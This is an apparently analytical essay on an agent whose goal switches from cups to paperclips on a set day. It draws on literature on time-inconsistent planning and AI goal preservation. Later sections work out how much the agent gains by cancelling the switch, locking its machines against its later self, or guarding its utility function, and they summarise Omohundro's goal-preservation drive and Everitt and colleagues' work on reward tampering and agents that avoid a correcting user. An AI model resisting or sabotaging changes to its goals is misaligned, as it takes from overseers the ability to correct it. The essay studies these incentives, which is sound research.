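Diminishing returns may be a better explanation. Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke (2009), in *Workers, sexuals, or both?*, found that a colony should divide its effort between workers and sexuals if workers become less efficient as their numbers grow. *How competition between overlapping generations can influence optimal egg-laying strategies* (2023) adds competition between larvae of different ages and still predicts that the number of workers grows and then declines, as field researchers have observed. Its predicted dates of change also depend on the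 colony's circumstances in much the same way as in the 1976 model. So the broad pattern predicted by the 1976 model has held up better than its sudden change.

The hedging result doesn't carry over directly to the workshop, because Mitesser and colleagues score a colony by the geometric mean of its yearly output, while the workshop agent's score is its total number of items. For two years that produce 10 and 40 reproductives, the geometric mean is 20, while the ordinary average is 25. A single year with none makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other years are, so maximizing it favors caution.

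Even an agent that adds up items should stop building a little earlier if everything might end without warning. A commenter on *Toy problem*, a LessWrong post about whether to increase production or use it, suggested handling an uncertain end date by discounting later rewards. This is exact if the risk of ending is the same at every moment. With g = 1/2 and a risk of 0.1 per day, the agent should stop building about 2.2 days before the latest possible end instead of 2, according to Huong's formula (with σ close to zero).

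### Paperclips made or paperclips in existence

The dated goal in the workshop counts paperclips *made* after the switch. If the goal instead counts paperclips *in existence* after the switch, the agent should start the original factory at once, because paperclips made in December also count. Suppose the factory makes 100 paperclips an hour, running it costs nothing, and the paperclips last forever. If the agent starts it at noon on 1 December instead of 18:00 on 31 December, it enters the new year with 72,600 more paperclips.

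In the workshop, making paperclips early takes time that could go into cups. Suppose each paperclip that exists at the end of day 10 is worth w cups, whenever the agent made it. If w is less than 1, the agent should keep its schedule and make cups until day 6. If w is more than 1, it should never make a cup, because even on day 1 a paperclip is worth more.

A rule like Mercator's, which adds up the paperclips that exist at each moment, also rewards making them sooner. If it counts only days 7 to 10, a paperclip made on day 7 scores four paperclip-days and one made on day 10 scores one. A machine built on day 7 makes half a paperclip on each of the last three days, which scores 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3. Making a paperclip by hand on day 7 scores 4, so the agent no longer builds that day, even though the machine would make one and a half paperclips in total.

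### When the date of the switch is uncertain

Suppose the switch is equally likely to come after day 4 or after day 8, and the agent learns which only when day 4 ends. The workshop is again the basic one, where the machines can make either item but cannot build other machines, and where only paperclips made after the switch count.

A machine built on day d, no later than day 4, makes (4 − d)/2 cups and 3 paperclips if the switch comes early. If the switch comes late, it makes (8 − d)/2 cups and 1 paperclip. The expected value is

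½ · [(4 − d)/2 + 3w] + ½ · [(8 − d)/2 + w] = (6 − d)/2 + 2w.

This equals the value of a machine when the switch is certain to come after day 6, the average of the two dates. During the first four days, the agent can therefore use the old rule and build if d < 4 + 4w. It doesn't need to hedge, because a machine makes half an item a day in either case and can change from cups to paperclips for free.

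From day 5 the agent knows the date and can adjust. With w = 1/4, it builds on each of the first four days. If the switch has come, it goes on building through day 7, breaks even on day 8, and then makes paperclips by hand. If not, it knows that the switch will come after day 8, and on any day before then it builds if

(8 − d)/2 + w > 1, or equivalently d < 6 + 2w.

For w = 1/4, the agent therefore builds on days 5 and 6, then makes cups by hand on days 7 and 8. If the switch had been certain to come after day 6, the agent would have made cups on days 5 and 6 instead.

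The average is a poor guide for a specialised factory with a start-up time. Suppose the agent needs the original factory from the midnight that ends either 24 or 31 December, and the factory takes six hours to start. If the agent is ready for the earlier date and the switch comes on the later one, it pays for a week's upkeep, worth 2 cups. If it waits and the switch comes early, it has to start the factory at midnight and loses six hours of production, worth 6 cups. With a probability p of the earlier date, it should start at 18:00 on 24 December if

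6p > 2 · (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1/4.

If the two dates are equally likely, their average is noon on 28 December. An agent that planned for that date would miss the switch if it came early and have several days of upkeep before the switch if it came late.

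## What does an agent build if it judges everything by its present goal?

In the original puzzle, a present-goal agent has no reason to prefer one starting time over another, because they all lead to the same number of cups. When a commenter pointed this out, the puzzle's author asked how the commenter could call the forecasts equal. The forecasts differ by a great many paperclips, but the agent values only cups until midnight.

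The commenter also asked whether the author had tried writing code, which would have forced him to decide what breaking a tie at random means. If a program draws one starting time from the whole of December, it will, on average, start the factory in the middle of the month. If it instead tosses a coin every hour to choose between starting and waiting, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that it will still be waiting after ten hours.

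Exact ties are rare outside thought experiments, since a real paperclip factory takes up power or space that could have been used to make cups. As Long pointed out, even a tiny loss of cups is enough to make the agent wait for the switch. But if warmth from the factory dries the clay faster and brings the agent even a hundredth of a cup, it starts the factory at once for the sake of the cups, with paperclips as a side effect.

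### Cups on all ten days

A present-goal agent has a reason to build machines in the workshop, because they can make cups. How much it builds depends on whether it predicts what its later self will do with them.

An unforesighted agent assumes that it will go on making cups. It expects a machine built on day d to make half a cup on each remaining day, or (10 − d)/2 cups in all, in exchange for the one cup it could have made by hand. Building pays if

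(10 − d)/2 > 1, or equivalently d < 8.

The agent therefore plans to build for seven days and work by hand for three, which would give it 24 cups. It follows this plan for six days. On day 7 its goal changes, and its later self converts all six machines to paperclips. By then the agent has made 7.5 cups. The machine it built on day 6, which it expected to make two cups, never makes any.

A foresighted agent knows that a machine will make cups only until day 6. Before the switch, it therefore follows the same schedule as a dated-goal agent with w = 0. It builds machines on days 1 to 3 and works by hand from day 4, when building another machine would only break even. It makes 9 cups and leaves three machines.

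| Agent | Builds on | Cups | Machines after day 6 | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforesighted, goal changes | days 1–7 | 7.5 | 6 | 16.5 |
| Foresighted, goal changes | days 1–3 and 7 | 9 | 3 | 10.5 |
| Goal never changes | days 1–7 | 24 | 6 | 0 |

The agent with foresight loses 15 cups because of the switch, and the agent without it loses 16.5, so foresight saves only 1.5 cups. An agent could gain much more by cancelling the switch, or by locking its machines to cups, than by only predicting the switch.

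The unforesighted agent loses 1.5 cups by not foreseeing the switch, while its later self gains six paperclips. The workshop still produces the 24 items the agent planned, but 16.5 of them are paperclips. The foresighted agent produces only 19.5 items. This is the better result by its own goal, although someone who counted total output would think it had managed the workshop badly.

The mistake can do far more harm if machines can also build machines, as in the fast-growing version of the workshop. The unforesighted agent expects to make about 51 cups if it puts all its output into growth for the first seven days, so it has made no cups by the time of the switch. Its later self then makes about 51 paperclips. The foresighted agent stops growing after day 3, makes about 10 cups, and leaves enough equipment for its later self to make about 15 paperclips.

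An agent might know the date of the switch and still plan in the unforesighted way. This would happen if its program stored the date correctly but used the present goal to predict all its later actions. There are also agents in between. Suppose the agent gives probability q to its later self converting the machines. A machine built on day d is worth (6 − d)/2 + 2 · (1 − q) cups to it, so it builds if

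d < 8 − 4q.

If q is below 1/2, the agent builds on all six days, as it would if it didn't know about the switch. It has to be fairly confident that the switch will come before it changes its plan, because preparing for a switch that never comes loses it 4.5 cups (it makes 19.5 instead of 24), while ignoring a switch that does come loses it only 1.5.

This is also the dated-goal rule, d < 4 + 4w, with 1 − q in place of w. An agent that is three-quarters sure of the switch and places no value on paperclips therefore builds the same machines as one that is certain of the switch and values a paperclip at a quarter of a cup.

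### Later selves as other players

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described two strategies for people who expect to abandon their own plans. They can bind themselves in advance, or they can look for the best plan "among those that [they] will actually follow", which he called consistent planning. He used the term "spendthrifts" for people who do neither because they don't notice the problem.

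Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share the income from an estate. The oldest brother decides how to divide it, but each year the oldest dies and the next takes over, with his own view of who deserves what. The brother in charge may therefore give his favourites extra now, because his successor will not favour them. The foresighted cup agent does something similar when it makes cups by hand on days 5 and 6, while it still controls the labour. Anything it invests will soon belong to its later self, which will want paperclips.

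Later economists turned this comparison into a formal game. *Variance strikes back* (2025) credits Pollak (1968) and Peleg and Yaari (1973) with treating a person's successive selves as separate players, each with its own objective. Peleg and Yaari wrote about changing tastes, which are closer to the cup agent's situation than Strotz's examples of impatience. According to *Me, myself and I* (Hernández and Possamaï, 2021), Goldman (1980) gave one of the first proofs that such games have an equilibrium under quite general conditions.

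To solve the workshop as a game, give each day its own player and begin with the last:

- On days 10, 9 and 8 the players want paperclips. A new machine would make one at most, so they work by hand.
- On day 7 the player also wants paperclips. It converts every machine and builds one more, as in the dated-goal schedule.
- On day 6 the player wants cups. It knows that the day 7 player will convert whatever it leaves behind, so a new machine would make no cups and it works by hand.
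- On day 5 a new machine would make half a cup, and on day 4 it would make one. On days 3, 2 and 1 it would make 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so those players build.

Each player treats the later players' choices as facts about the world, like the output of a machine. It can't choose the whole plan it would like best, because other players carry out part of it.

Lattimore and Hutter give a smaller example in which this changes the first move. An agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or collect 1 and move on. If it moves on, it then chooses either 3 at the second step and nothing at the third, or 1 at the second and 3 at the third. At the first step, the agent weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights rewards at the two remaining steps by 3 and 1.

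| Option | Rewards | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 4 | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Move on, then take the 3 at once | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Move on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent without foresight moves on because it expects the 9, but at the second step it takes the 3 at once and ends with 5 by its original weights. An agent with foresight sees that it cannot get the 9 and takes the 8. In the workshop, the corresponding numbers are 24 for the plan the agent would like, 9 for the best it can get, and 7.5 for what it gets by pursuing the impossible plan.

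### Equilibrium plans without a single goal behind them

An agent can plan by working backwards only if there is a last day to start from. Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 18 shows that an equilibrium plan also exists without a last day, provided that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, each reward is between 0 and 1, and the expected value of everything after a given day approaches zero as that day gets later.

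The proof cuts the problem off after a certain number of steps, solves this shorter version backwards from the last step, and repeats this with later and later cut-offs. Some sequence of the resulting plans agrees with a limiting plan for longer and longer stretches. If a self could gain by departing from the limiting plan, it could also gain by departing from a plan in this sequence with a late enough cut-off, because the rewards beyond the cut-off are too small to cancel the gain. But the plans in the sequence are equilibria, so no self can gain by departing from the limiting plan.

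There may be several equilibrium plans, and they may differ in value. One example is the agent that looks only one step ahead and, without foresight, puts off a growing reward forever. With foresight, it prefers to wait for the larger reward if it expects its next self to stop. If it expects its next self to go on, it stops now, because otherwise it sees no reward within its horizon. The selves must therefore alternate between stopping and going on, which leaves exactly two equilibrium plans. The agent either stops at the first step and gets 1/2, or stops at the second and gets 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self should pick the second plan, since it moves first and does better that way.

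The workshop has a milder version of the problem. On day 4 the foresighted agent makes 9 cups in total whether it builds a fourth machine or works by hand, so either choice can be part of an equilibrium plan. Its later self would prefer that it build, because the extra machine would bring two more paperclips. But the agent's current goal of making cups gives it no reason to choose building, even though building wouldn't reduce its cup total.

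The foresighted cup agent builds like an agent with a dated goal, but Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 21 shows that some foresighted agents are not equivalent to any agent with a single unchanging goal, at least when that goal consists of one fixed set of weights on dates. The game between selves therefore cannot always be redescribed as ordinary planning with such a goal.

The proof uses two worlds, and chance decides which one the agent is in. The first is the example above, in which a foresighted agent takes the 4. In the second, the reward at the second step is 1 instead of 3, so the second self passes it up and waits for the 3 at the third step. The first self can then count on the plan worth 9, so it moves on instead of taking the 4.

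An agent with one fixed set of weights would not behave like this. If it prefers the 4 in the first world, it has rejected both ways of moving on. The second world makes one of those rejected options worse and changes nothing else, so the agent should still take the 4 (unless two options were exactly tied). The foresighted agent changes its choice because its later self, which has a different goal, would have preferred that option before it was made worse.

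### Whether foresight always helps

Foreseeing a change in tastes sometimes makes no difference to what an agent does. Selden and Wei report a result of Pollak's about a consumer whose satisfaction from each period's spending is proportional to the logarithm of the amount. Even if her tastes change, she spends the same whether or not she foresees the change. If her later self splits the remaining money differently from how she would, her total satisfaction falls by an amount that doesn't depend on how much money is left. She can't reduce this loss by spending more or less today, so predicting it doesn't affect her choice.

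It can also do harm. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies agents that multiply immediate burdens and benefits by a factor b and give all later dates equal weight. Suppose b is 2 and an agent has to write a report. The work takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday.

On Thursday, the unforesighted agent feels a cost of 2 for writing the report now and expects a cost of 1.5 on Friday, so it waits. On Friday, it feels a cost of 3 and expects 2.25 on Saturday, so it waits again and writes the report on Saturday at an actual cost of 2.25. The foresighted agent knows on Thursday that if it waited, it would put the work off again on Friday. It therefore compares a felt cost of 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday, and writes the report at once at an actual cost of 1. If the cost keeps growing by half each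 day for ten days, the unforesighted agent's actual cost is about 38 and the foresighted agent's is 1.5.

Now suppose the same numbers are rewards, and the agent can take only one. The foresighted agent knows that on Friday it would take the 1.5 rather than wait for 2.25. On Thursday it therefore compares an immediate reward of 1, which feels like 2, with 1.5 later, and takes the 1. The unforesighted agent waits on Thursday because it wrongly believes it will hold out for the 2.25, then takes the 1.5 on Friday. Its mistake about its own behavior leaves it with more than the foresighted agent. Over ten days, the foresighted agent still takes the 1 on the first day, while the unforesighted agent gets about 26 out of a possible 38.

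Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the pattern in these examples is general. When the aim is to minimize cost, a foresighted agent's cost is never more than b times the lowest possible, but an unforesighted agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. When the aim is to collect rewards, the unforesighted agent always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, but the foresighted agent may get an exponentially small share.

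The cup agent doesn't run this second risk, as long as it measures success in cups. The harm in the reward example comes from a chain of selves who each distrust the next, but the cup agent's goal changes only once, and its selves on days 1 to 6 all want the same thing. They could copy whatever an agent without foresight would do, and their later self would respond just as that agent's later self would. They would do something else only if they correctly expected more cups from it. This argument would fail for an agent whose goal was due to change every morning.

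### Learning and computing an equilibrium plan

An agent can also gain foresight by observing its own behavior. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, consider an agent without foresight that repeatedly faces the same decision about when to stop, such as when to leave a casino. After each round, it assumes its later selves will do what they did in that round, and it chooses its best response at every date.

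Hu and Zhou prove that in a problem with T periods the agent reaches the foresighted plan after at most T − 1 rounds. The choice at the last date is correct from the start, and each round corrects at least one earlier choice. They use the number of rounds to measure how inconsistent the agent's preferences are.

The same training works in the workshop after only one round, even though the workshop isn't a stopping problem. No machine affects the value of another, so once the agent has seen its later self convert the machines, it knows what a machine is worth on every day before the switch. The agent in the puzzle gets no practice round because its goal changes only once, so it has to work out beforehand what its later self will do.

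A related difficulty arises when programs search for equilibrium plans. Standard policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method, starts with any plan, computes its value, improves the choice at each point, and repeats. This works for an agent with one goal because each improvement raises the value of the whole plan. When an agent's goals conflict over time, an improvement by one self's standard may be a loss by another's. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, address this by updating the last date first and working backwards, so that each self responds to the updated choices of later selves. They prove that this method reaches an equilibrium plan in problems with a fixed last date.

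Without a last date, the agent has no point from which to work backwards. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, August 2026) made progress on this case. In its model, rewards can depend on when they arrive and on the date and situation from which the agent judges them. The agent also gets a small bonus for randomising, of strength λ. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/λ), where the value is calculated by taking its later selves' behaviour as given. The smaller λ is, the more the agent concentrates on its best actions.

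If the agent discounts the future strongly enough, each round of policy iteration shrinks the remaining error by at least a constant factor θ, which is less than 1. Cao and Wang turn this into a guarantee about the original problem, without the bonus. In a problem with finitely many situations, no self can gain more than ε by departing from the nth plan, where

ε ≤ C · [λ · (1 + |ln λ|) + θ^(n−1) · E],

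E is the error of the first guess, and C is a constant. They believe this is the first such guarantee for problems with conflicting selves.

Because θ is proportional to 1/λ, reducing the bonus makes the first term smaller but slows convergence. If λ is too small, θ exceeds 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. So for a given discount rate, more computing time can't bring the guaranteed error to zero.

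Cao and Wang also show how the method can fail when discounting is weak. In their example, an agent in a bad situation loses 2 at every step it stays and a further 4 when it leaves. If it expects its later selves to leave promptly, it prefers to stay for now and let them take the loss of 4. If it expects them to stay, it prefers to leave at once. The program revises all the selves' choices together, so it alternates forever between "everyone leaves" and "everyone stays". Hu and Zhou's agent avoids this because its problem has a last date. The workshop agent avoids it for the same reason, and can find its plan with pencil and paper.

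### Working out what an inconsistent agent wants

Someone watching an agent that lacks foresight can easily misread its goal. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a program that infers an agent's preferences from its actions while allowing for mistakes such as a lack of foresight. Their agents walk around a small grid map looking for somewhere to eat, and they discount hyperbolically, so nearby food is especially tempting.

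Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café without foreseeing that a doughnut shop on the way will tempt her. She gives in and eats there. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café.

In the model, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Alice assumes that d steps from now she will weigh her options as she does today, with rewards at that point already discounted for d steps. Beth makes her prediction with the delay reset to zero, which is how she will see things when she gets there. The equivalent difference for a cup agent is whether its planning program predicts the choice on day 7 using the goal of day 1 or the goal of day 7.

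The inference program runs this model in reverse, calculating how likely many different combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting, randomness and foresight are, given the observed route. From Alice's walk, it infers that she either behaves very randomly or lacks foresight. If she lacks foresight, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

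Evans and colleagues then compared the program with people in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew the area, and showed them earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. People gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it.
- They gave other people no background and asked them to write their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and plain preferences were now more popular than temptation. For example, several people could suppose that Beth had been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program and the participants agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation.
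- They showed 50 people three walks by one agent, which ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. Of these people, 54% thought that it preferred the café, and the program gave this a probability of 0.59. A version of the program without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

The third result is weaker evidence about people than it looks, because its stated margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. But it does show that a reasonable model of the agent can reverse the obvious conclusion we would draw from counting its choices. The second experiment may be more relevant to the cup agent, since it shows how many explanations remain possible when the observer doesn't know what the agent believes.

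In the workshop, an observer who sees six machines at the end of day 6 and assumes that the agent plans correctly with one fixed goal will conclude that it values a paperclip at half a cup or more. But if the agent is unforesighted, it gives paperclips no value. The observer could find this out by asking on day 6 what the machines will make the next day, because an honest unforesighted agent would answer "cups".

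## Can the earlier goal bind the later one, or bargain with it?

Even with foresight, the present-goal agent makes only 9 cups in the workshop, compared with 24 if its goal never changed. It may therefore do better to try to influence the goal change than to plan around it.

Suppose one day's labour is enough to cancel the switch. The agent loses least by doing this on day 6, because a machine built then would make only 2 cups by the end of day 10. Without those 2 cups, it finishes with 22. If cancelling takes two days, the agent finishes with 19.5 cups, and if it takes four, with 13. If it takes five, the agent finishes with 9, the same as if it had left the switch alone.

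Even a long shot can be worth trying. Say the agent builds for four days, makes a cup by hand on day 5 and spends day 6 on an attempt that works with probability p. It ends with 8 cups if the attempt fails and 20.5 if it succeeds, so it should try if

8 + 12.5p > 9, or equivalently p > 0.08.

Neither an unforesighted agent nor one with a dated goal would give up a single cup for this.

### Why an agent would protect its goal

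The general version of this argument is older than the cup puzzle. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have several tendencies, or "drives", unless their designers counteract them, including a drive to protect their utility functions from modification.

Omohundro explained the reasoning briefly in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). A system that can change its own software will evaluate each change as it would any other action. Judged by its current goal, a faster algorithm helps for the rest of the system's existence, but a change of goal does harm for just as long. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them, so that it works against everything it had wanted.

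Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, for instance if it wanted the function stored inside it to equal zero for as long as possible. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting a part it never expects to use. An agent might also visibly add a taste for revenge to deter attackers, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. None of these applies to the cup agent, although deterrence matters more than he suggested.

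The argument holds only if the agent judges the future by its present goal and predicts that a new goal would change what it does. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates these two conditions by comparing three kinds of agent. Its "ignorant" agent corresponds to the unforesighted one here, and its "realistic" agent to the foresighted one.

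| Kind of agent | Judges later outcomes by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the goal in force at the time | either its present or its new policy | seeks it |
| Ignorant | its present goal | its present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | its present goal | its new policy | avoids harmful changes |

The hedonistic agent judges outcomes much as the puzzle's author thought an agent should. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent can choose its own utility function, it can do no better than to install one that gives every outcome the top score. They imagine a chess program that does this through a bug it finds in its text interface, and then has no reason to win games. The result doesn't refute the author's answer, because the cup agent can't choose its new goal, but it does suggest that an agent that judges outcomes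 his way would prefer almost any easy goal to paperclips.

### Theorem 16

In the formal model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also picks the policy it will use at the next step, which may be the policy it already has. Let u₁ be its initial utility function. After a history h, the value of an action a that installs policy π′ is

Q₁(h, a) = E[u₁ + γ · V₁(π′)],

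where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V₁(π′) is the value, still measured by u₁, of everything that happens once π′ is in charge. Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose first policy π₁ maximises this value. If π(t) is the policy it has at step t, after any changes it has made to itself, then

Q₁(h, π(t)(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

The agent's later actions serve its original goal exactly as well as the actions its original policy would have chosen. It may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but never in a way that it expects to reduce u₁.

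Besides the two conditions in Omohundro's argument, the proof needs an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. Under this assumption, the agent's utilities and beliefs depend on what happens in the world, not on the mere fact that it has modified itself. This rules out an agent that enjoys changing its goal and a world where the agent is treated differently because of its goal.

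The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted as well as possible so far and is considering a new policy that would achieve less expected u₁ than π₁ after some observation it might make next. Because the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, installing that policy would have lower expected value than keeping π₁, so an agent that acts as well as possible won't install it. The next policy is therefore also as good as π₁, and the same reasoning applies to the one after that.

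Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. Theorem 16 shows this for every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random, but only in situations the agent can reach by following its policy. The agent may therefore hold absurd instructions for situations that will never come up.

On day 1, a foresighted cup agent would refuse to press a button that immediately changed its goal to paperclips. On the evening of day 10, it might press the button or not, because no more cups depend on the choice.

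This doesn't settle the cup puzzle, however. Everitt and colleagues say they consider only changes an agent makes to its own utility function, not changes somebody else makes to it. In the puzzle, somebody else makes the switch, so an agent can satisfy Theorem 16 every day through day 6 and still want paperclips on day 7.

### When the change comes from outside

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that includes outside changes to an agent's reward function, the rule that turns the state of the world into a score. At each step, the next reward function depends on the one currently installed, the state of the world, what the agent does and what its user intends. The same formula therefore covers an agent that edits its own code and a user who sends it an update. It also covers a scheduled switch if the state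 includes the date.

Their Claim 2 is about agents that evaluate the future by their current reward function and take into account that later actions will follow a later one. The only reason such an agent can have to influence its later reward function is to preserve the current one, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The reward function is private, so that which function the agent has does not directly affect the rest of the world.
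- It is uninformative, so that the agent learns nothing from it about how the world will develop.
- It is state-based, so that the score depends on the state of the world and not on which function is installed.

The argument uses a causal diagram to show that, given these assumptions, the later reward function can affect the agent's present score only through the agent's own later actions. If the agent cares about its later reward function, it does so because those actions will follow that function, and it wants them to serve its present goal. The method can only rule incentives out, so Claim 2 doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist the switch, which it may have no means of affecting.

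The paper illustrates the claim with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent's designers want diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Other squares flip the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds. The best policy for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to make both rewards positive and collect everything. An agent of the kind in Claim 2 avoids the user's square and the sign-flipping squares, and collects rocks.

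This agent is in much the same position as the cup agent, except that it can put off its switch forever by taking a different route. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan as if no change were coming and don't avoid the user. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, presents an "indifferent" agent with no motive to manipulate how its values are selected.

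### Locking the machines

Suppose the agent can't stop the switch but can use day 6 to lock every machine it has built, so they keep making cups whatever its later self wants. A machine built on day d will then make (10 − d)/2 cups, as it would if the goal never changed. The agent builds one machine a day on days 1 to 5. The machines make 7.5 cups by the end of day 6 and 10 more on days 7 to 10, for a total of 17.5 cups, compared with 9 without the lock.

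With the lock, the agent again has a reason to build after day 3. Locking is worthwhile if it takes up to three days' labour, which would still leave the agent with 12 cups. If locking took four days, the agent would get only 8.5 cups and should leave the machines unlocked.

The lock yields 4.5 fewer cups than cancelling the switch, which gave 22 cups for the same day's labour. The difference comes from the work the later self does with its own hands and one new machine. The lock doesn't cover that work, so the later self uses it to make paperclips.

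The lock also has to withstand the later self, who wants the five machines back. Suppose breaking the lock takes two days. The later self works on it on days 7 and 8, while the machines make 5 more cups, and then spends two days making paperclips with the machines and its own labour. It ends with 7 paperclips, compared with 4.5 if it had left the lock alone, so it breaks the lock, and the earlier self ends with 12.5 cups. If breaking the lock takes three days, the later self would get only 3.5 paperclips by doing so, and it leaves the lock alone. Even quite a weak lock can therefore hold if the later self has little time left to use the machines.

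The philosopher Derek Parfit gives an example of a person trying to bind his later self in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and criticises the passage. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is "his corrupted later self".

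He inherits, his ideals fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. She refuses, because she gave her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged one can't release her from it. Parfit approves of her refusal. He thinks an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects a person to their earlier self. These links can weaken over time, and so can the force of a promise between earlier and later selves.

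Beck objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's document. If the two selves are so separate that the later one can't release the wife from her promise, then the earlier one can't sign away what the later one will own. Parfit held that nobody can bind another person by a promise, but the document binds the later self, who on this reasoning is another person. Beck adds that after twenty years the wife may also be a different self from the woman who promised. And if her husband's earlier self counts as dead, she may be a widow with no power over the document.

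The complaint about ownership applies less to the cup agent than to the Russian, because the Russian gives away land he doesn't yet have, while the cup agent locks machines it built with its own labour when its goal was still cups. Beck's point would apply fully to a stronger device that made the later self spend days 7 to 10 making cups by hand. Neither objection changes how much the lock is worth in cups. Whether the earlier self has any right to use the lock depends on how one should weigh the selves against each other, and calculating what the machines produce can't settle that.

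### A bargain that neither self can make

A lock leaves the later self worse off, but a bargain could leave both selves better off than if the earlier one merely planned around the switch. Suppose the agent also builds on days 4 to 6, as an agent that didn't foresee the switch would. The earlier self would lose 1.5 cups, and the later self would gain 6 paperclips. If the later self then kept one machine on cups for its four days, it would give back 2 cups.

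| Arrangement | Cups | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Foresighted plan | 9 | 10.5 |
| Six machines, nothing handed back | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| Six machines, one kept on cups | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| Lock on day 6 | 17.5 | 4.5 |

The earlier self gains half a cup from the bargain and the later self gains four paperclips. Both would benefit if the later self made any number of cups between 1.5 and 6 in return for the machines. But the earlier self has to build the machines first. By day 7 all six are standing, and each cup the later self makes would mean one fewer paperclip, so it won't make any. The earlier self foresees this and goes back to making cups by hand on day 4 or 5, so the bargain is not an equilibrium plan.

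Two traders who met every week might keep such a bargain, because whoever cheated would lose the next deal, but the cup agent's two selves deal with each other only once. If the goal were due to change back to cups on day 11, the later self might have a reason to keep its side of the bargain, since it could want something from its successor. The final self in any such series would still be tempted to cheat.

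The lock makes bargaining worse in one respect, because an earlier self that can lock its machines doesn't need the later self's consent and will lock all five. The workshop then produces only 22 items, while six unlocked machines would produce 24. Both selves would prefer to skip the lock, build the sixth machine and have the later self make 11 cups, for totals of 18.5 cups and 5.5 paperclips. But that deal also depends on a promise that the later self has no reason to keep.

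### Keeping to the plan anyway

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that an agent can stick to its plan without a lock. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it settled on it earlier, even when its later preferences favour something else. A resolute cup agent would build six machines and, as planned, keep one of them on cups from day 7.

The obvious objection is that the agent made the plan under a goal it no longer has. On day 7 it wants paperclips, and the machines are there whether or not it keeps its word, so making 2 more paperclips serves its only goal better than making 2 cups. To keep its word, it must either act against that goal or value keeping its word, in which case its goal was never just paperclips.

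A defender can reply that the machines exist only because the agent was going to keep its word. Suppose the earlier self can inspect, on day 4, the program that will run on day 7. If that program keeps bargains, the earlier self builds the machines and the later self ends with 14.5 paperclips. If it breaks bargains, the earlier self doesn't build them and the later self ends with 10.5. Judged by paperclips alone, the program that keeps bargains does better. The switch replaces the agent's goal, but nothing in the story requires it to change how the agent makes decisions.

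Both sides can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether rationality is a property of the single choice on day 7 or of the program that makes it. Decision theorists have not settled the question, but a designer could build either kind of agent regardless.

Resoluteness is less useful for carrying out the plan the agent would like best on day 1, which is 24 cups. That plan leaves the later self with no paperclips, whereas the later self would have had 10.5 if neither self had been resolute. The argument from the better program then counts against keeping to the plan, because the later self would do better by its own goal if it abandoned the plan. So resolute choice may support a bargain between the selves, but it doesn't give the earlier self control over the later one.

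### When an agent gains by changing its own goal

If the world reacts to an agent's goal, the assumption that the goal is private fails, and so does the argument for always preserving it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collect such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to increase utility as measured by its current function. In most cases, the change can do this only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its goal.

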